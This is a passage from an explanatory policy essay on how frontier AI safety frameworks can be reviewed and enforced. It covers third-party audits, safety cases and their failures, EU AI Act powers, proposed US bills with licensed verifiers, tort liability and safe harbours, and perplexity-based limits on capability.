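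Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR says it wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions. But a reviewer who needs permission to publish has less protection than the Illinois auditor, whose report the developer must publish in at least redacted form.

Reviews of this kind remain largely optional. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Anthropic as saying only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). But the practice has spread beyond one company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment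 of the risks from AI agents that they use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Safety cases

Anthropic's argument resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British regulators required safety cases from offshore oil companies after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator has to explain why its installation is safe, and the regulator challenges the explanation.

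For the invented company, the main claim might be that its new model will not give anyone serious help in making a biological weapon. The company could support it with four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What a critic would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Any model that could give serious help would score at least 80 on the exam | Models known to be good at the relevant laboratory work all scored above 80 | How many such models did the company test? |
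| This model cannot score 80 | It scored 74 on the official run | Why did it score 83 after an engineer reworded the questions? |
| The version people will use is no more capable than the one tested | A record of every change since the exam | Can users connect it to specialised software? |
| The exam covers every stage at which a model could help | Biologists' analysis of how someone might make a weapon | Did anyone independent look for stages they had missed? |

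The argument for the main claim needs all four to be true. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. Real safety cases rarely allow such a simple calculation. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. The model might be harmless even if one of the claims is false, but the company would then need a different argument to show it.

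An auditor checking adherence would look only at the claim in the second row, and might check nothing beyond the score of 74. The other claims are assumptions behind the company's rule, and a safety case requires the company to write them down where critics can challenge them.

#### The Nimrod and the search for supporting evidence

A safety case can also be worthless. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the safety case "riddled with errors" and concluded that it had "missed the key dangers".

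The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. But many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) included "audits of process only" among the failings of the military's safety cases. He had already recommended calling them "risk cases" instead, to discourage people from assuming safety at the start.

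Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). According to the summary in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one of the main problems she raises is confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. An AI company's staff would face the same temptation while also working towards a release date.

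Defenders of safety cases accept much of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, reject some of the criticisms but call the charge of confirmation bias credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that producing a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, gives the fullest reply. Wilkinson helped regulate the British offshore industry after Piper Alpha, and argues that the remedy for confirmation bias is rigorous challenge by a capable regulator. Fixed rules also don't avoid the difficulty of proving safety, because they depend on an unwritten argument that anyone who follows them will be safe. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of the British offshore rules, which found good support for the view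 that the rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. But Wilkinson agrees that it is hard to show how many disasters safety cases have prevented.

This is a good defence of safety cases under a strong regulator, but a much weaker one when an AI company writes the safety case, chooses the reviewer and can ignore the result. A reviewer can partly make up for this by looking for reasons the main claim might be false before reading the company's reasons for thinking it true.

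### Would the auditor only be replacing the developer's judgement?

Suppose the invented company and its auditor agree that a release has a 1 in 50,000 chance of helping someone carry out a catastrophic attack. The company considers anything below 1 in 10,000 acceptable, but the auditor would accept at most 1 in a million. They disagree only about how much risk is acceptable, and nothing in an auditor's training makes the auditor's limit the right one. Another auditor might accept 1 in 20,000, and the company could hire that one next year. Without an agreed limit, an opinion that the framework is "adequate" may depend more on the auditor's own tolerance for risk than on the framework.

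This objection is right about the final verdict, but an auditor can find many kinds of inadequacy without deciding how much risk is acceptable:

- **The evidence may not support the conclusion.** METR could show that a survey with "<50%" as its lowest answer did not establish a very low risk, whatever limit one prefers.
- **The framework may leave out a hazard it should cover.** If the company claims to address catastrophic misuse and never mentions cyberattacks, no numerical limit is needed to see the gap.
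- **Following the framework may not keep risk within the company's own limit.** If the company promises to stay below 1 in 10,000 and the auditor's estimates run from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, the framework fails by the company's own measure.

The last kind of finding needs a stated limit, which today's frameworks rarely give. An auditor could still publish a range of estimates and say which limits the company would meet. With estimates between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000, for example, the release would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 but not one of 1 in a million. Officials or the public could then argue about what the limit should be. The estimates would often be very rough, and an auditor might sometimes have to report that the evidence is inconclusive.

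The objection also applies to the developer, who has no special authority to choose the limit either and earns money from the release. An auditor's judgement could be better simply because the auditor has less to gain. That is a reason to publish both judgements, but not to let a private firm decide what risks everyone else should bear. The IAASB's guidance similarly treats an audit as more likely to have a rational purpose if the report's users helped to select the criteria.

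### Expertise, payment and liability

Judging a framework takes more expertise than checking whether a company followed it. ISAE 3000 requires the person in charge to know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion, though specialists can do part of the work. Few organisations have experts in all of biology, cyberattacks, AI research and auditing. METR did not deeply investigate Anthropic's claim that AI research is an early indicator for other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialist organisations for parts of the audit.

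More reviewers with deeper access also create more chances for secrets to leak. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One. They recommend recording which files reviewers open and making them read the most sensitive documents in a secure room.

Payment by the company is probably a bigger problem when auditors judge whether a standard is adequate than when they check adherence to it. If an auditor reports a score of 86 as 76, someone else might expose the lie. But it is hard to prove that a fee influenced an auditor who called a doubtful threshold "reasonable", because the auditor can defend that as a professional judgement. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay for audits at their third level. For lower levels, they propose public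 disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

An auditor that recommends a new threshold may end up checking its own advice, which accountants call a self-review threat. The company could avoid this by having one organisation review the framework's adequacy and another check adherence to it.

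Liability might discourage auditors from giving an opinion on adequacy. Under the Illinois act, a catastrophe can mean damage of more than $1 billion, over 1,600 times the highest fee that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a first-level audit. A firm that could be sued for that amount might refuse the work or qualify its opinion so heavily that readers would learn little from it. But full immunity would give auditors less reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the law protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, without leaving a gap in which nobody is liable.

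## Could a government or a court decide what is safe enough?

An auditor can find gaps in a developer's framework, but the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear belongs to legislators, regulators and courts. A regulator can set a limit in advance or stop a model that looks dangerous, while a court usually decides only after someone has suffered harm. The European Union already has procedures for correcting weak AI standards, and members of the US Congress have proposed several different ones.

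### How the EU AI Act deals with a weak standard

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems separately from general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit and policing, or as safety components in products such as medical devices. The act sets broad requirements for them on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Turning those requirements into something a company can test takes several steps:

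1. The European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards.
2. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that meets the standard then has a "presumption of conformity" with the parts of the law it covers, as a medical device would.
3. A national government or the European Parliament can make a formal objection if it thinks the standard falls short. The Commission can then withhold the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.
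4. Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications itself, as it can for medical devices. It can do this only if the standards bodies have refused the work, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate, and no suitable standard is due soon.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a harmonised standard limits its average error across all applicants. The software meets the standard but wrongly rejects older people far more often than younger ones, much as the oximeters passed on average while misreading dark skin. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the company assesses its own conformity, so outsiders might not notice the problem before employers start using the software.

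Under Article 82, if a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, the authority must require the company to remove the risk. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified. Like the FAA's unsafe-feature finding, Article 82 allows officials to act against something that meets every written requirement. But it does not specify how much risk is too much, and officials can use it only after someone has discovered the problem.

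#### General-purpose models

Article 82 applies to high-risk systems, so it would not cover the invented company's model unless somebody built the model into such a system. The Commission has other powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate a model, for example after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The act calls large-scale risks from the most capable models "systemic risks". If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the company for stronger safeguards. The Commission can also ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

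A company that ignores the European Commission's request for safeguards can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can make the request because of the risk, even without a breach, so a company could follow its framework and the EU's Code of Practice perfectly and still have to do more. But the company does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

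| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's enforcement powers over those models, including Article 93 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

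EU legislators postponed the last two dates largely because the harmonised standards were not ready. CEN and CENELEC had missed the Commission's original 2025 deadline. The Commission can already act against a dangerous general-purpose model, but because of the delay, Article 82 will have little to apply to until the end of 2027.

### What the US bills propose

American officials already influence some releases without a law of this kind. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. On 8 July 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. Congress has not decided what evidence a company must provide in such a case, or what officials should do if the evidence is weak.

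Several proposals would put the government's role into law. The first was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. They then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in committee that September. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

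Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer then published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government some power to block dangerous models.

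| Proposal | Who sets the standard? | Who judges a model? | Who can block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | The government | A licensed private verifier | A court, if a state or federal attorney general asks |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer writes its framework; Commerce sets minimum requirements | A licensed private verifier, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
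| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | A licensed private verifier | The government |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Independent verifiers | The government, by refusing the approval a release needs |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

The SAFE AI Act would differ most from the Illinois approach, because the government would both write the standard and test models against it. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argued in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "No industry gets to police itself". A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had similarly asked the Senate in September to have the government set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory.

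The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to start. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the first year of Illinois audits had started. Passage is far from certain, since only one Republican backs the draft. In the states, the strictest bills have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

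#### State laws

One of the main disputes has been whether a federal law would replace state audits. The July FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws among the act's targets. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed by then, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

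### How a licensed verifier would judge adequacy

Of these proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' July *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows in most detail how a private body might judge whether a standard is good enough. "Large" developers would need an annual adherence audit, with wording close to that of the Illinois act. "Very large" ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess whether a company's framework and safeguards are adequate.

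The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is likely to produce $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion:

> Expected cost of disaster = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The model passes easily, because $50 billion is more than $10 billion. But many people would not call a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster acceptably low. If five companies each released such a model and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 4.9%. The benefits might also go mostly to the companies and their customers while the harm fell on other people. American nuclear law is stricter, because it does not let the NRC consider costs when deciding what protection is adequate.

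The test does give the verifier a legal reason, which the Illinois auditor lacks, to question the company's own threshold. A verifier could report that the virology exam measures the wrong skills, that the model scored 83 when someone reworded the questions, and that the company should test practical laboratory skills instead. The verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain what it would do about the recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that was enough.

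But the company might be able to refuse a recommended fix. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the reports, but it does not list refusing a fix as a violation. The Commerce Department could perhaps close this gap through regulations.

The Commerce Secretary could block the model only if the catastrophic risk was "present or impending". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. A company that ignored an order could owe up to $10 million a day.

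A model could therefore fail the benefit test without anyone having the power to stop it. If its expected harm exceeded its benefits, but a disaster was only slightly more likely next year than this one, a court might not agree that the risk was impending. The emergency procedure would also become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it could limit informal arrangements like the one for GPT-5.6. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, raised a related concern that a leaked draft from Anthropic arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

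### Would verifiers compete on leniency?

The idea of licensing private verifiers dates back to at least 2023, when, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of meeting them. The foundation argues that developers will avoid slow or incompetent verifiers, and that verifiers will do rigorous work because the Commerce Department can take away their licences.

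One objection is that developers will also avoid strict verifiers, and that verifiers will become more lenient to keep their clients. In Gujarat, the plants chose and paid their auditors, who often passed plants that were over the limit. The July FRONTIER Act would still let developers choose their verifier, but it would require reports on verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would also report each year on how independent the verifiers were.

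The threat of losing a licence works only if officials can recognise bad work. Under the July bill, the Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. Officials might not discover the problem for a long time. A verifier that approved a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have only about a 1% chance of being exposed by that catastrophe within ten years. To catch lenient verifiers earlier, officials would have to repeat some assessments, and the bill would let them order extra ones to do so.

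The July bill would remove another incentive by protecting verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury from a verifier's wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might make firms more willing to act as verifiers, but a verifier that was merely careless would risk little more than losing its licence.

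Competition could do more good if someone other than the developer chose the verifier. Random assignment, as in the Gujarat reforms, would let verifiers compete on the quality of their methods rather than on pleasing the companies. Virginia's legislature has moved more slowly, and its SB 384 calls for a study of licensed verifiers before the state adopts them.

### Why industry custom does not settle what is reasonable

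Courts can also judge a standard, by deciding whether a company that followed it took reasonable care. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the storm warnings. The court found that the crews would have taken shelter if they had heard the warnings.

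Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, so the owners of these two could say they had followed industry practice. Judge Learned Hand did not accept that as a complete defense, and the owners were held liable. He reasoned that an entire industry might be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

A frontier developer that relied on industry best practice might have the same difficulty. If five developers used the same poor virology exam, a court could still find that a reasonable company would have used a better one. The victims could win by showing that a specific, affordable precaution was available and would probably have prevented the harm. The court would not have to decide what the perfect test was.

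Following a government rule usually isn't a complete defence either. Under the general American approach, set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, complying with a statute is evidence that a company was careful, but a jury can still find that it should have done more. Illinois's audit could therefore help a developer in court without deciding the case. The auditor's report might also help the victims, if it recorded the 83 and the company had ignored it.

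The exceptions arise mainly where federal law overrides state lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a device that had been cleared by comparison with one already on the market, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) it blocked a suit over a heart catheter that had gone through premarket approval, a closer review of safety. The rulings depended on the wording of the statute, but together they suggest a sensible principle for AI, that a company should get more protection from lawsuits when an official review has examined safety closely.

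#### What liability can and cannot do

In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

> B < P × L

P here is best read as how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Suppose a better biology test would cost the invented company $2 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The test would avoid $10 million in expected harm, so a company that expected to pay for the harm would have a good reason to buy it.

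But if the company has only $1 billion, it cannot pay more than that, so the test reduces its expected liability by only $1 million, and it might decide not to spend the $2 million. Victims may also struggle to prove that a model contributed to an attack, and damages cannot undo a catastrophe. Liability is probably more useful against the many smaller harms AI can cause, and for giving companies a reason to look for dangers that no written standard mentions.

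The SAFE AI draft would strengthen that incentive by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An EU directive that member countries must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective software can seek compensation without proving that its maker was careless.

### Safe harbours for certified developers

Some proposals would give certified developers more protection than the usual rule does. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have created private bodies to certify AI developers, under the supervision of the state's attorney general, and given certified developers a legal advantage in lawsuits over injuries and damage to property. Lawyers call such protection a safe harbour. Its effect depends on how strong it is:

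| Rule | What the certificate does in court | What victims can do if the standard was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Usual American rule | Counts as evidence of care | Show that a reasonable company would have done more |
| Rebuttable presumption | Makes the court presume that the company was careful | Try to overcome the presumption with evidence to the contrary |
| Complete defence | Ends the claim, unless an exception applies | Very little |

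A safe harbour can do some good by giving companies a reason to seek certification voluntarily and letting them know in advance what they must do to avoid liability. If the certified standard is strict, the public may gain more from wider compliance than victims lose in court.

A safe harbour does the opposite when the standard is weak. Suppose a certifier accepts the virology exam and the threshold of 80, and the company can use the certificate as a complete defence. The better test would still be worth $10 million to the public, but it would no longer reduce the company's liability. The company would have less reason to look for dangers outside the standard, and nobody could use a lawsuit to show that the standard was inadequate. In effect, the certifier would have the final say on what was required, a role the court had in *The T.J. Hooper*.

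A rebuttable presumption would be less harmful, provided victims can obtain the company's test records. Legislators could also withdraw the protection whenever a company knew of a serious danger that the standard missed, such as the one indicated by the score of 83. The July FRONTIER Act instead gives immunity to the verifier, not the developer. It also leaves generally applicable state laws in place, which should include most negligence law.

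### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed another way to set a limit, in which AI companies would agree on how far models may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

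An agreement of this kind could help with the race that Anthropic cited when it dropped its unilateral pause commitment, since every company would face the same limit. But it would need a way to compare models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

> Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words or parts of words in the test, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next at position i. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8, and one that always gave it 1 in 4 would have a perplexity of 4, so a lower number means better prediction. Perplexity takes little computation and doesn't require a panel of judges to mark the answers.

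Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but raised three problems with the measure:

- It misses much of what makes models capable. Two models can predict text equally well while only one can run a long project on a computer.
- It is easy to game. A company might, for example, make a model slightly worse at predicting the test texts without making it any less useful or dangerous.
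- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving its prediction of text.

Perplexity could therefore have the same weakness as tonnage in the lifeboat table. Bigger ships tended to carry more people, and models that predict text better have tended to be more capable. But once a limit depends on one of these measures, companies have a reason to improve their models in ways the measure does not capture. A group of tests would be harder to game, though companies would have to agree on which tests to include and how to weight them.

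The companies would also have to agree on who decides whether safeguards are adequate. If they decide themselves, they would still be writing their own standard, although each would need its rivals' consent to weaken it. The SAFE AI draft would give some of this power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

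### Do governments know enough?

A common objection to government standards is that officials do not know where to set them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the Great American AI Act, gives the same reason for licensing private verifiers instead of having CAISI run the tests.

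Funding is also a problem. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) puts CAISI's current funding at $15 million a year and proposes $100 million. If a thorough audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose cost $3 million a year per developer, auditing six developers would cost $18 million, more than CAISI's current budget. The July FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary to oversee the verifiers but sets no budget for that office, and one critique is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

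Supporters of regulation can reply that a government does not have to invent the tests. It can set the level of safety and require the company to prove, by any method it chooses, that it has reached that level. British regulators do this when they ask offshore oil companies for safety cases. The July FRONTIER Act does something similar with verifiers, who would propose their own methods and explain how they would keep them up to date. A rule like this is less likely to become obsolete than one that prescribes a particular test.

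This is a good reply to the complaint that officials will choose the wrong tests, but officials still need to recognise weak evidence. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, and it was worthless. CAISI would need staff who could ask the kind of questions METR would about a survey of 16 employees, and enough access to check the answers. Funding for experts may therefore be as important as the wording of the law.

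Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which will probably be common. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before release, so uncertainty could keep a model off the market. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company could release the model unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, so it could usually release a model whose risks were uncertain. If approval is required, a cautious regulator could delay useful medicines or defences against cyberattacks for months. Such delays are easier to justify for the few models that might help someone kill thousands of people than for every new chatbot.

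If the law put the burden of proof on the invented company, an official reviewing its model could ask why the model scored 83 on reworded questions, and refuse approval until the company gave a convincing answer. The official would not need to know whether 80 was the right threshold.
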